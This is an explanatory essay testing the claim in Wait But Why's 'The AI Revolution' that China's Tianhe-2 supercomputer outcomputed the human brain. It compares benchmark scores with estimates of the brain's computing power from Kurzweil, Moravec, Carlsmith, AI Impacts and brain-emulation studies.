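# Did China's Tianhe-2 outcompute the human brain? The claim in Wait But Why's "The AI Revolution"

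## What the essay said and what Tianhe-2 was measured to do

China's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou. From June 2013 until June 2016, it held first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. In *The AI Revolution*, a widely read essay about artificial intelligence, Urban (2015) wrote on his blog Wait But Why that Tianhe-2 already did more calculations per second than a human brain.

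The first half of the two-part essay appeared on 22 January 2015. Four months later, Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, guessed that the two posts were among the most-read introductions to the subject since the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology, recommended the series in *Wait But Why* (Guan, 2015), calling it "a perfect primer for the layperson".

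Urban discusses Tianhe-2 while explaining what it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle any intellectual task a person can. If an AI system is going to be as intelligent as the brain, he wrote, "it'll need to equal the brain's raw computing capacity." He measured that capacity in calculations per second (cps) and used Kurzweil's estimate of about 10^16 cps, or 10 quadrillion, for the brain. Tianhe-2, the fastest computer of the day, ran at about 34 quadrillion cps, so Urban considered it to have already beaten the brain. He was not much impressed in practical terms, because the machine needed 24 megawatts of power, compared with the brain's 20 watts, and had cost $390 million. But he concluded that the raw hardware power for AGI was technically already available in China.

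The remaining obstacle was price. The computing power that $1,000 could buy had risen from about a trillionth of the brain's capacity in 1985 to a thousandth in 2015, and Urban expected that pace to produce an affordable computer with the brain's power by 2025. *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (Pant, 2025) repeats the 1985 to 2015 series.

Urban claimed only that Tianhe-2 could perform more calculations per second than the estimate he used for the human brain. He did not say that the machine was intelligent, or that loading the right program would make it so. He treated software as a separate and harder problem.

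### Two different units

The first problem with the comparison is what the two numbers count. The 34 quadrillion is a count of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Physics Today's *Chinese supercomputer retains top spot* (2013) describes one such operation as a single computational step on a number with an exponent, such as 6.37 × 10^3. In practice, that means an addition or a multiplication. A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second. The definition must also specify a precision, the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. The TOP500 test uses 64 bits, or about 16 decimal digits.

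A brain has nothing that obviously corresponds to this. Dettmers (2015) explains how its working cells, called neurons, signal. A neuron "fires" by sending an electrical pulse down a long fibre. At the fibre's endings, the pulse releases chemicals that drift across a tiny gap to the next neuron and make it more or less likely to fire. This junction is called a synapse. *Hostages* (2026) puts the totals at about 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.

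The cps unit doesn't specify what counts as a calculation in the brain. One pulse arriving at one synapse could be one calculation, a thousand, or a small fraction of one, depending on how much of the chemistry matters. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises Kurzweil's 10^16 as the amount of computing he thought would suffice for "functional equivalence" with all the brain's regions, rather than a count of events in the brain. Functional equivalence means that a computer does the same jobs, by whatever means. Urban therefore compares a measured rate of 64-bit arithmetic with an estimate of how much arithmetic, of no specified kind, would be enough to do those jobs.

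Taken literally, the contest would be no contest. A person with pencil and paper needs several minutes to multiply two 16-digit numbers.

### The machine's record

Urban was right to call Tianhe-2 the fastest computer of its day, and "about 34 quadrillion" operations per second is a fair rounding of its measured speed. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, in *China Builds World's Fastest Supercomputer* (2013), gave 33.86 quadrillion for the TOP500 run and 54.9 quadrillion for the peak. The TOP500 figure had not changed by November 2014, when IEEE Spectrum's *Tianhe-2 Continues Reign As World's Best Supercomputer* covered the last list before Urban's essay.

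The peak speed is calculated by multiplication from the parts list. Tianhe-2 had 32,000 ordinary Intel processors, each with 12 cores that ran at 2.2 billion cycles per second and could do eight operations per cycle, for a total of 6.8 petaflop/s. Another 48,000 accelerator chips, at almost exactly a trillion operations per second each, supplied the other 48.1 petaflop/s. No program ever runs at the peak speed, because that would require every core to have work to do on every cycle.

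The 33.86 petaflop/s figure was measured in a run of Linpack, the TOP500 benchmark, in which a computer solves a huge system of linear equations. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500 ranking, wrote a report on Tianhe-2 in 2013, before the machine was complete. Datamation quoted his account of an early run on 14,336 of its 16,000 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. The run took a little over five hours and reached 30.65 petaflop/s out of a possible 49.19, an efficiency of 62.3 percent. The final result had nearly the same efficiency.

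Dongarra's report also puts the computer's power use at 17.6 megawatts, or 24 megawatts with cooling. Urban used the second figure. Sources disagree on the cost. The essay's $390 million corresponds to a budget of 2.4 billion yuan, while Datamation repeated a figure of about $290 million. The gap is large, but it matters only for judging affordability, and the machine was very far from affordable at either price.

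Tianhe-2's computing speed was 3.4 times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. It drew 24 megawatts with cooling, 1.2 million times as much power as a human brain, or 880,000 times as much without cooling. With cooling included, it used about 7 megawatts for each brain's worth of computing, roughly 350,000 times what a human brain uses.

That last ratio is less reliable than the other power figures. The brain uses about 20 watts whatever it is computing, but "megawatts per brain" depends entirely on Kurzweil's estimate. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, complained that assuming a number of operations per second for the brain and then calculating its energy use "will give you any answer you want". He was responding to an energy estimate that, by his arithmetic, implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which he thought was higher than most estimates. With that number in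 place of Kurzweil's, enough Tianhe-2 hardware to match the brain would draw roughly 280 gigawatts.

### Why Linpack flatters a computer

Linpack is close to the best case for a machine like Tianhe-2 because it does a lot of arithmetic for each number it stores. It solves n equations in n unknowns, with every unknown appearing in every equation. The computer stores n^2 coefficients and does about (2/3)n^3 additions and multiplications to solve the system. That is about (2/3)n operations per coefficient, and that number grows with the size of the problem.

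In the early run Dongarra described, each of the 14,336 nodes used 50 gigabytes of memory, about 717 terabytes in total. A 64-bit number takes up 8 bytes, so this could hold about 9 × 10^13 coefficients, enough for a system of about 9.5 million equations. Solving that system takes around 5.7 × 10^20 operations, which would take 5.1 hours at 30.65 petaflop/s. This agrees with the time he reported. The processors did about six million operations for every number in memory.

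Few real programs come close to that. Fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it, so a program that does few calculations with each number leaves the processors waiting for data. Physics Today noted in 2013 that the TOP500 assessment doesn't account for how quickly a computer moves data internally.

Lockwood (2016), in *An uninformed perspective on TaihuLight's design*, calculated how much this can reduce performance, using TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that took first place from Tianhe-2. He considered a program that does 5.3 operations for every byte it reads, which is highly optimised by most standards. Each of TaihuLight's processors could in theory do 3 trillion operations a second, but on this program its memory could supply data fast enough for only 0.75 trillion. A 93-petaflop/s computer would therefore perform like a 23-petaflop/s one.

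Dongarra and others designed a second benchmark, HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients), to expose this weakness. Like Linpack, it solves linear equations, but each equation involves at most 27 of the unknowns, and the processors do about two operations with a coefficient before they need the next one. Tianhe-2 ran HPCG at about 0.58 petaflop/s, which is 1.7 percent of its Linpack score and about 1 percent of its theoretical peak. It is also about a seventeenth of the 10 quadrillion calculations per second that Kurzweil estimated for the brain.

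Tianhe-2 therefore equals 3.4 brains on Linpack or 0.06 of one on HPCG, and the cps unit gives no ground for choosing between them. The lower score has some merit, because a computer that imitated the brain directly would have a workload more like HPCG than Linpack. Each neuron connects to only thousands of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so a table of all possible connections would be almost entirely zeros, and a passing signal uses each connection once. But Kurzweil's figure does not require direct imitation, and a program that did the brain's jobs another way might suit the hardware much better.

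Precision has the opposite effect, because both benchmarks require 64-bit arithmetic and a synapse is unlikely to work to 16 decimal digits. At 32 bits, Tianhe-2's chips could do about twice as many operations per second. The performance figures in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) show how much this choice can matter. It lists Tianhe-2 at 54.9 petaflop/s at 64 bits and the V100, a single graphics chip from 2017, at 0.125 petaflop/s at 16 bits. On paper, about 440 V100s equal the whole supercomputer, but at 64 bits it would take about 7,000.

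### Other machines over the line

If 10 quadrillion calculations per second is the right threshold and Linpack the right test, Tianhe-2 was not the only computer above the threshold in January 2015. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had scored 17.59 petaflop/s, and Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore in California, had scored 17.17. Japan's K computer had reached 10.51 in November 2011, more than three years before Urban wrote, so by his standard the raw power for AGI was available first in Kobe and next in the United States.

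In 2008, when the fastest computer in the world had just passed 1 petaflop/s, the blogger Cameron Reilly predicted that a supercomputer would surpass the brain by 2012. He used the same figure for the brain as Urban, 10 quadrillion calculations per second, and later noted that Titan had reached it on time. None of these crossings of the threshold produced anything like a general intelligence. That doesn't contradict Urban, whose claim was only about hardware, but it does make passing the threshold seem less significant.

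### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. He liked Urban's posts and generally agreed with them. In his reply, he goes through them quotation by quotation. He never mentions Tianhe-2, but he disagrees with the requirement that the comparison is based on.

Muehlhauser wrote that an AI system does not have to equal the brain's computing capacity to equal its intelligence. Its design could be very different from the brain's, as a plane's is from a bird's, and a more efficient design might surpass people in every relevant field with much less computing power. He thought there was room for improvement, "especially since evolution is a very dumb designer." On this view, the more computing power a system has, the less efficient its design needs to be.

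This weakens the argument more than any dispute about benchmarks. If the amount of computing that AGI needs depends on its design, then 10^16 is not a minimum that hardware has to reach. Depending on how efficient the program was, AGI might have run on a much smaller machine than Tianhe-2 or needed a much larger one. The brain's computing capacity is still worth estimating, because the brain shows that at least one design reaches human level with that much computing.

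Muehlhauser did expect computing power to pass the brain's, "speaking loosely", before anyone knew how to build AGI. But four months after Urban told his readers that this had already happened, Muehlhauser wrote that it "probably" would.

He also suggested in passing another measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS). It counts how many links of a network a computer can follow each second, so it tests communication more than arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that this measure is valuable because it is relatively independent of the estimates that Kurzweil and others made from computation. It also partly addresses the complaint about Linpack, which requires little data movement.

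Urban does not seem to have returned to the comparison. In a later talk at the Wharton School, he repeated much of the essay, including its median expert forecast of 2040 for AGI, but Knowledge at Wharton's fairly long report on the talk has nothing about Tianhe-2.

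## How Kurzweil arrived at 10 quadrillion

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) looked for brain regions whose work engineers had already reproduced in software. He took the amount of computing the software needed and multiplied it by the ratio of the brain's size to the region's. His figure is therefore a functional estimate, and he compared the approach to an artificial pancreas. Implantable devices then in trials measured a patient's blood glucose and released insulin to match without simulating pancreatic cells, which he considered unnecessary.

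He wanted only the nearest power of ten, and he used three regions.

The retina calculation comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He used it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) to forecast that cheap computers would match the brain in the 2020s, and Kurzweil adopted a slightly later version. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, partly processes images before sending them to the brain. It detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. Moravec knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions per detection, or a billion instructions a second in total. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of retinal tissue that does this work, so scaling up by weight gives 7.5 × 10^13 instructions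 a second for the whole brain. Kurzweil rounded this to 10^14.

His second region was part of the hearing system. People locate a sound partly from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Lloyd Watts, an engineer who built software models of hearing, estimated that matching the human ability to locate sounds takes 10^11 cps. Kurzweil estimated that the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 10^14 cps again.

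The highest estimate came from the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. A University of Texas simulation reproduced the function of a patch of 10^4 neurons using about 10^8 cps, or 10^4 cps per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^15 cps.

Kurzweil chose 10^16 after making the three calculations, none of which gives that number. He chose it as "a more conservative figure" because the reverse engineering of the brain was at an early stage. A higher figure is more conservative here because it means computers will take longer to match the brain.

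Urban wrote that Kurzweil scaled up several professional estimates by weight and always got a total of around 10^16. In Kurzweil's book, only the retina estimate uses weight, and the totals are 10 to 100 times lower. The error understates Urban's case, because Tianhe-2's score equals 34 to 340 brains on the totals Kurzweil calculated, rather than 3.4. But Urban's readers could not tell that the 10^16 included a safety margin, or that Kurzweil had set its size by judgement.

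The number may have an older source. In a talk published as Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second and described a hundred trillion connections all computing at once. That figure is exactly a hundred trillion connections multiplied by 200 signals a second. Kurzweil does the same multiplication in his 2005 book, but gets a much higher estimate.

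### Simulating every neuron

Kurzweil thought 10^14 to 10^16 cps would be enough to reproduce human abilities, but that copying a particular person's memories and personality into a computer might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He estimated 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections. A connection needs about five milliseconds to reset, so it can pass at most 200 signals a second. That gives 2 × 10^16 signals a second across all connections, which he rounded down to 10^16. He allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to capture the complicated interactions it sets off in the receiving neuron, for a total of 10^19 cps.

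Tianhe-2 falls short of this by a factor of about 300, or nearly 600 without the rounding.

Kurzweil called 10^19 an upper bound, and parts of it are generous. By his own account, most simulations used considerably fewer than 1,000 calculations per signal. He also assumed that every connection carries 200 signals a second, its maximum rate, all the time. In *Brain limits*, Ralph Merkle assumed only about ten impulses a second but ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil, and arrived at 10^16 synapse operations per second.

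Still, 10^19 is an upper bound only for the level of detail that Kurzweil chose. A forum thread that shares its title with Moravec's paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes John Stevens, who wrote in Byte magazine in 1985 that a Cray supercomputer would take at least several minutes to simulate the complete processing of one retinal nerve cell for a hundredth of a second. If the Cray did 100 million operations a second and took three minutes, that is 1.8 × 10^12 operations for each second of one cell's activity, compared with the 10^9 that Moravec allowed for the entire retina.

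### Does the scaling work?

Moravec picked the retina because it was easy to access and its function is "straightforward compared with the brain's other mysteries". Those are good reasons to study the retina, but they make it doubtful that the retina is representative of the rest of the brain.

He also changed his mind about how to scale from the retina to the whole brain. In an earlier version of the estimate, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled by neuron count and got 10 trillion operations a second. The 1998 paper scales by volume, with a brain 100,000 times as large as the retina, and gets ten times as much. Scaling by the neuron counts in that paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only one trillion.

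Kurzweil used weight for the retina and neuron count for the other two regions. This matters because he argued that similar answers from different regions corroborate the method. With neuron count for all three, the answers are no longer similar:

| Region | Computing needed (per second) | Neurons | Per neuron | Scaled to 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 | 10^8 | 10 | 10^12 |
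| Sound localization | 10^11 | 10^8 | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Cerebellum patch | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10,000 | 10^15 |

The retina's cell count includes its light-sensitive cells. Leaving them out would raise the retina-based estimate somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a thousandfold spread.

Scaling the cerebellum by size instead raises the estimate. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of Kurzweil's later book, says the cerebellum holds three quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of the brain's volume. At 10^4 cps per neuron, the cerebellum alone would need 7.5 × 10^14 cps, and a brain ten times as large would need 7.5 × 10^15. The same regional figures can therefore give estimates from 10^12 to nearly 10^16 cps, depending on whether one scales by neuron count or by size.

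There is no strong reason to prefer either. Much of the brain's bulk is wiring and supporting tissue, and neurons differ enormously. Kurzweil noted that Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellum, each receive about 200,000 inputs, compared with about 1,000 for a typical neuron.

The cerebellum is also unusually regular, with only a few types of neuron in a wiring pattern that repeats billions of times. The cortex, the folded outer layer that does most of the brain's higher-level work, may take more computation to simulate. If the cerebellum holds three quarters of the neurons, and the simulated patch was typical of it, the Texas figure covers most of the brain's cells. The remaining quarter would then need about 37 times as much computation per neuron to bring the total up to 10^16. That is possible, but a simulation of the cerebellum can't confirm it or rule it out.

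A brain region may also do more than the program that supposedly replaces it. Serendip Studio objected that Moravec had counted the instructions for only one of the retina's many tasks. The objection is sound, though Serendip Studio's alternative is worse than Moravec's estimate because it supposes, "for fun", that a neuron can send a million signals a second. Moravec put the maximum at about 1,000. The objection also applies to Watts's figure, because the time difference between the ears is only one of the cues people use to locate a sound, and the regions that process it may do other things.

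All of this could make the estimates too low, but they could also be too high. A more efficient program might detect an edge in ten instructions, and Kurzweil's figure of 0.1 percent of the brain for the hearing regions was a minimum. If those regions make up more of the brain, scaling up from them gives a smaller total.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second allows 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he said was probably not enough to simulate a real one. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that imitate the combined function of about a thousand neurons at a time. Nobody had such programs for most of the brain, and they might turn out to be impossible to write.

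Moravec also checked his eye-based estimate against chess. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match as support. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain performed 10^16 calculations per second, the efficiency would have to be about 1 in 3,000, which is hardly less believable.

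The three regional estimates are not very independent either. Different people produced them from different tissue, but each relies on the rest of the brain being about as easy to imitate as the part already imitated. Engineers probably started with the easier parts. If so, all three estimates are too low, even though they agree. Kurzweil's extra factor of 10 to 100 may be a reasonable allowance for this, but he had no way to calculate how large it should be.

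He also had business ties to two of his three sources, though that doesn't make their figures wrong. He disclosed in his endnotes that he was an investor in Moravec's robotics company, Seegrid, and sat on its board, and that he advised Watts's company, Audience.

The units also don't match exactly. Moravec counted instructions, which Kurzweil conceded are slightly different from calculations but thought close enough for a rough estimate. An instruction may add two numbers or just move one out of memory, while Linpack counts only arithmetic.

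### A thousandfold error and eight years

Kurzweil's main defence was that precision hardly matters. He dated the Singularity, his name for a vast expansion of intelligence through merging with machines, to 2045. If his estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and a factor of a billion by about 21.

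A thousandfold increase is ten doublings. Kurzweil believed that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling every year, so the increase would take ten years at that rate. He expected the doublings to speed up, which cut the ten years to eight.

The doublings did not come faster. Nearly two decades later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil gave a doubling time of about sixteen months. He also reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when the earlier book came out, which fits that rate. At sixteen months per doubling, a thousandfold error means a delay of 13 years, and a millionfold error nearly 27. His general point still holds, because 13 years is a short delay for so large an error, but it is well over 50% longer than the delay he gave.

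The defence also assumes that hardware is the limiting factor. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and expected progress in understanding the brain to supply the software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) objects that he never compared the speed of that progress with that of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

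If computing power grows steadily, a large error in a forecast for 2045 delays the predicted date by only some years. Urban's claim doesn't have that leeway, because it was about one machine that already existed, and its margin was a factor of 3.4. If the brain needs four times as much computing as Kurzweil assumed, Tianhe-2 had not passed it.

### The 2024 revision

Kurzweil has since lowered his estimate. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, *The Singularity Is Nearer* puts the brain at 10^14 cps, a hundredth of the figure Urban used. The retina and hearing calculations had given this same figure in 2005, before Kurzweil added his margin. The reviewer also reports that if 10^14 turns out to be too low, Kurzweil expects computers will soon be powerful enough to simulate the protein activity in every neuron.

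By Kurzweil's current estimate, Tianhe-2's Linpack score equals about 340 brains, and even its HPCG score equals nearly six. But Tianhe-2 would also have been very late to pass the brain. The 2005 book describes IBM's Blue Gene/L, then under construction, which Kurzweil expected to reach 3.6 × 10^14 cps at around the time the book came out. That speed equals more than three brains by the same estimate, a decade before Urban's essay.

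## What other ways of estimating the brain's computing power give

The brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so a FLOP/s figure for it is an estimate of how fast a computer would have to be to match it. The estimate depends on whether the computer only has to perform the same tasks, by any method, or has to simulate the brain's workings down to some level of detail.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looked for an amount of computing power that would be enough to do what the brain does, though a cleverer design might need less. He compared this to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. The steel bridge has no clear "equivalent" in bricks, but an engineer can work out a number that would be enough for a brick bridge that does the same job.

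Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast when AI systems would match people at various tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and warned that those who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. He used four methods.

### Counting signals

Carlsmith put the most weight on a mechanistic estimate. He added up the computing needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for everything else that cells do to influence each other. For the signals that cross synapses, the formula is:

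synapses × signals per second at each synapse × FLOPs per signal

Carlsmith assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Kurzweil's upper bound assumed 200 signals per second, but the brain could not supply the energy for that. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of only 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

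The last input is the hardest to estimate. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOPs, which allows for complications the simplest model leaves out. One earlier estimate allowed 40 FLOPs just to describe how the response rises and fades over 20 milliseconds.

The lowest inputs, 10^14 synapses, 0.1 signals per second and 1 FLOP per signal, give an estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s. The highest, 10^15 synapses, 1 signal per second and 100 FLOPs per signal, give 10^17. Inputs near the middle, such as 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 signals per second and 10 FLOPs per signal, give about 10^15. Tianhe-2's Linpack score is 3,400 times the lowest estimate and a third of the highest.

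Kurzweil's upper bound depends heavily on the assumed signalling rate. At one signal per second, his 10^14 connections and 1,000 calculations per signal give 10^17 calculations per second, which is 3 times Tianhe-2's speed instead of about 300 times.

A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not a signal arrives. An integrate-and-fire model, which adds up the inputs and fires at a threshold, takes about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes about a million. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

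Tianhe-2's score divided by the number of neurons in the brain is about 340,000 FLOP/s per neuron. That is plenty to simulate integrate-and-fire neurons, but only about a third of what it takes to simulate Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

These figures include no computation for silent synapses. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At one step per millisecond, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so Tianhe-2 would be too slow even if each update took a single operation.

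Carlsmith thought the computing power needed for learning would probably fit within the same range, partly because many learning processes are slow, but he called learning a significant source of uncertainty. He expected the remaining mechanisms, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little to the total.

### Scaling up from vision

Carlsmith trusted functional estimates less. Moravec's figure for the retina, scaled up by a factor of 1,000 to a million, gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. But Moravec did not count the retina's ability to anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the signals of real retinal cells would take roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The same scaling then gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thought the networks might use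 far more arithmetic than the task requires.

Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes images. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition program, uses about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 per second at ten pictures a second. In his middle case, he multiplied this by 100 to bring the program up to human standard and assumed that the brain uses 1 percent of its visual cortex for the task. That is 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain, so scaling up gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for the whole brain. Other assumptions gave totals from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith called the adjustments "very made-up", and they affect the answer more than the program's measured operation count does.

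### What 20 watts can pay for

The third method gives an upper limit based on the brain's energy supply. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain's power of 20 watts is therefore enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, an ideal computer with the same power could do no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With 8-bit arithmetic, the limit is nearer 10^21 FLOP/s.

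This doesn't strictly limit how many FLOP/s a computer needs to match the brain, because the brain may work in steps that are nothing like FLOPs. Carlsmith still thought a requirement above the ceiling unlikely, partly because several of his experts were confident that the true figure was far lower. He also cites a 1998 estimate that real cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the physical minimum energy per bit, which would leave the brain with at most about 10^17 bit operations a second. But imitating one of those operations on a computer might take many FLOPs.

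### Moving information

The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain communicates no better than a V100 graphics chip, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

AI Impacts estimated the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS), treating each signal that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. It multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second to get 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. In May 2015, less than four months after Urban's essay appeared, *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer.

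That supercomputer was Sequoia, with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. Graph500, the ranking for this benchmark, lists Tianhe-2 at 2.06 × 10^12, which is between a ninth and a 310th of AI Impacts' estimates for the brain. The run used 8,192 of Tianhe-2's 16,000 nodes, but doubling the score would still give less than a quarter of the lowest estimate. Sequoia had about half of Tianhe-2's Linpack score but followed links more than eleven times as fast, so which machine came closer to the brain depends on the benchmark.

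The comparison is loose because a brain can't run the benchmark. The benchmark uses random networks with about 32 links per node, while AI Impacts estimates that the average neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 links.

AI Impacts also converted its TEPS estimate into FLOP/s. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, which gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. By that measure, Tianhe-2 equals 0.1 to 3.4 brains. But Tianhe-2 had about 8,000 FLOP/s per TEPS, even counting only half its Linpack score, so its communication was far worse relative to its computing speed than the conversion assumes.

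### Carlsmith's conclusion

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. Tianhe-2's Linpack score is 34 times the first figure, so by his judgement Urban's claim about raw arithmetic is more likely right than wrong. But he also gave considerable probability to figures between 10^15 and 10^21, most of which are beyond Tianhe-2.

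He also assumed a computer with enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy. Tianhe-2 reached only 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on HPCG, the benchmark that tests this, a little over half of what he thought would probably be enough.

### Copying the brain in more detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, or copying a brain's workings in a computer. Carlsmith lists their estimates of the computing power needed at different levels of detail. These include 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons, 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for a model that includes the cells' chemistry, and 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

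Tianhe-2 would be fast enough for the first of these and about 30 times too slow for the second. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry. If so, Tianhe-2 was between 30 times and 300 million times too slow. But the attendees weren't a representative sample of neuroscientists, and they were considering how to copy a brain, which Urban's argument didn't require.

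Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details matter. They calculated the requirements for a simpler emulation that uses integrate-and-fire neurons and a more detailed one that divides each neuron into five connected compartments, each with its own Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Both leave out long-term changes to synapses, so the emulated brain could not form new memories.

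The online summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale brain model would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. If all of Tianhe-2's nodes had 64 gigabytes, like those used in the Graph500 run, it had about a petabyte, so it came close on memory but was about 300 times too slow. Much of the computing goes into updating every neuron and synapse, typically every tenth of a millisecond. A program that updated synapses only when signals arrived could cut the computing by "a couple orders of magnitude", to about 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

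### How much computing does one neuron do?

Most of these estimates treat a neuron as a fairly simple device. Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, argued in 2015 that this made Kurzweil's figure far too low. A neuron receives most of its signals on branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce their own electrical spikes before any signal reaches the cell body. Dettmers compared a neuron to a convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network that passes small filters over its input. He gave the smallest cells of the cerebellum filters of 60 numbers and the large Purkinje cells filters of 50,000. His total for the brain was 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which he considered a lower bound because it left out the contribution of proteins and genes.

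Tianhe-2's Linpack score is about a 32,000th of that. Dettmers preferred to use its HPCG score, which makes the gap nearly two million.

Part of his total comes from his choice of method. He acknowledged that a technique that needs much less computation can reproduce the activity of real neurons accurately enough. He chose convolution because a network can learn its filters from data, which he compared to forming memories. That may be a good reason to use it in a model, but it doesn't show that a computer needs 10^21 FLOP/s to do the brain's work. He also assumed that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, which is hard to reconcile with Lennie's energy calculation.

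David Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem later tested the idea more directly, in a paper first released in 2019 and published in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers to predict it accurately, but a single hidden layer was enough once they removed the effects of one kind of synaptic receptor, called NMDA.

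Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 for the brain. At that rate, Tianhe-2 could run about 1.7 million neurons. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) describes the network as having five hidden layers, but removing two layers would not reduce the arithmetic much, because more than half of it is in the first layer.

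Beniaguev and colleagues themselves pointed out that a smaller network might do just as well. A more basic objection is that predicting everything a neuron does may be much harder than doing its job. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do what a supercomputer does even though it may take a supercomputer to predict it.

Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Suppose a simple neuron sums 1,000 inputs and then applies one more complicated operation that takes 10 FLOPs, for a total of 1,010. If ten dendrites each do the same with 100 inputs before the cell body combines their results, the total rises only to 1,120. Since a branching tree can't have more such junctions than inputs, the total can rise by a factor of about 11 at most. But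 Carlsmith noted that his own estimate counts operations only when signals arrive. If the dendrites need updating every millisecond, they could still multiply that estimate by 100 or 1,000.

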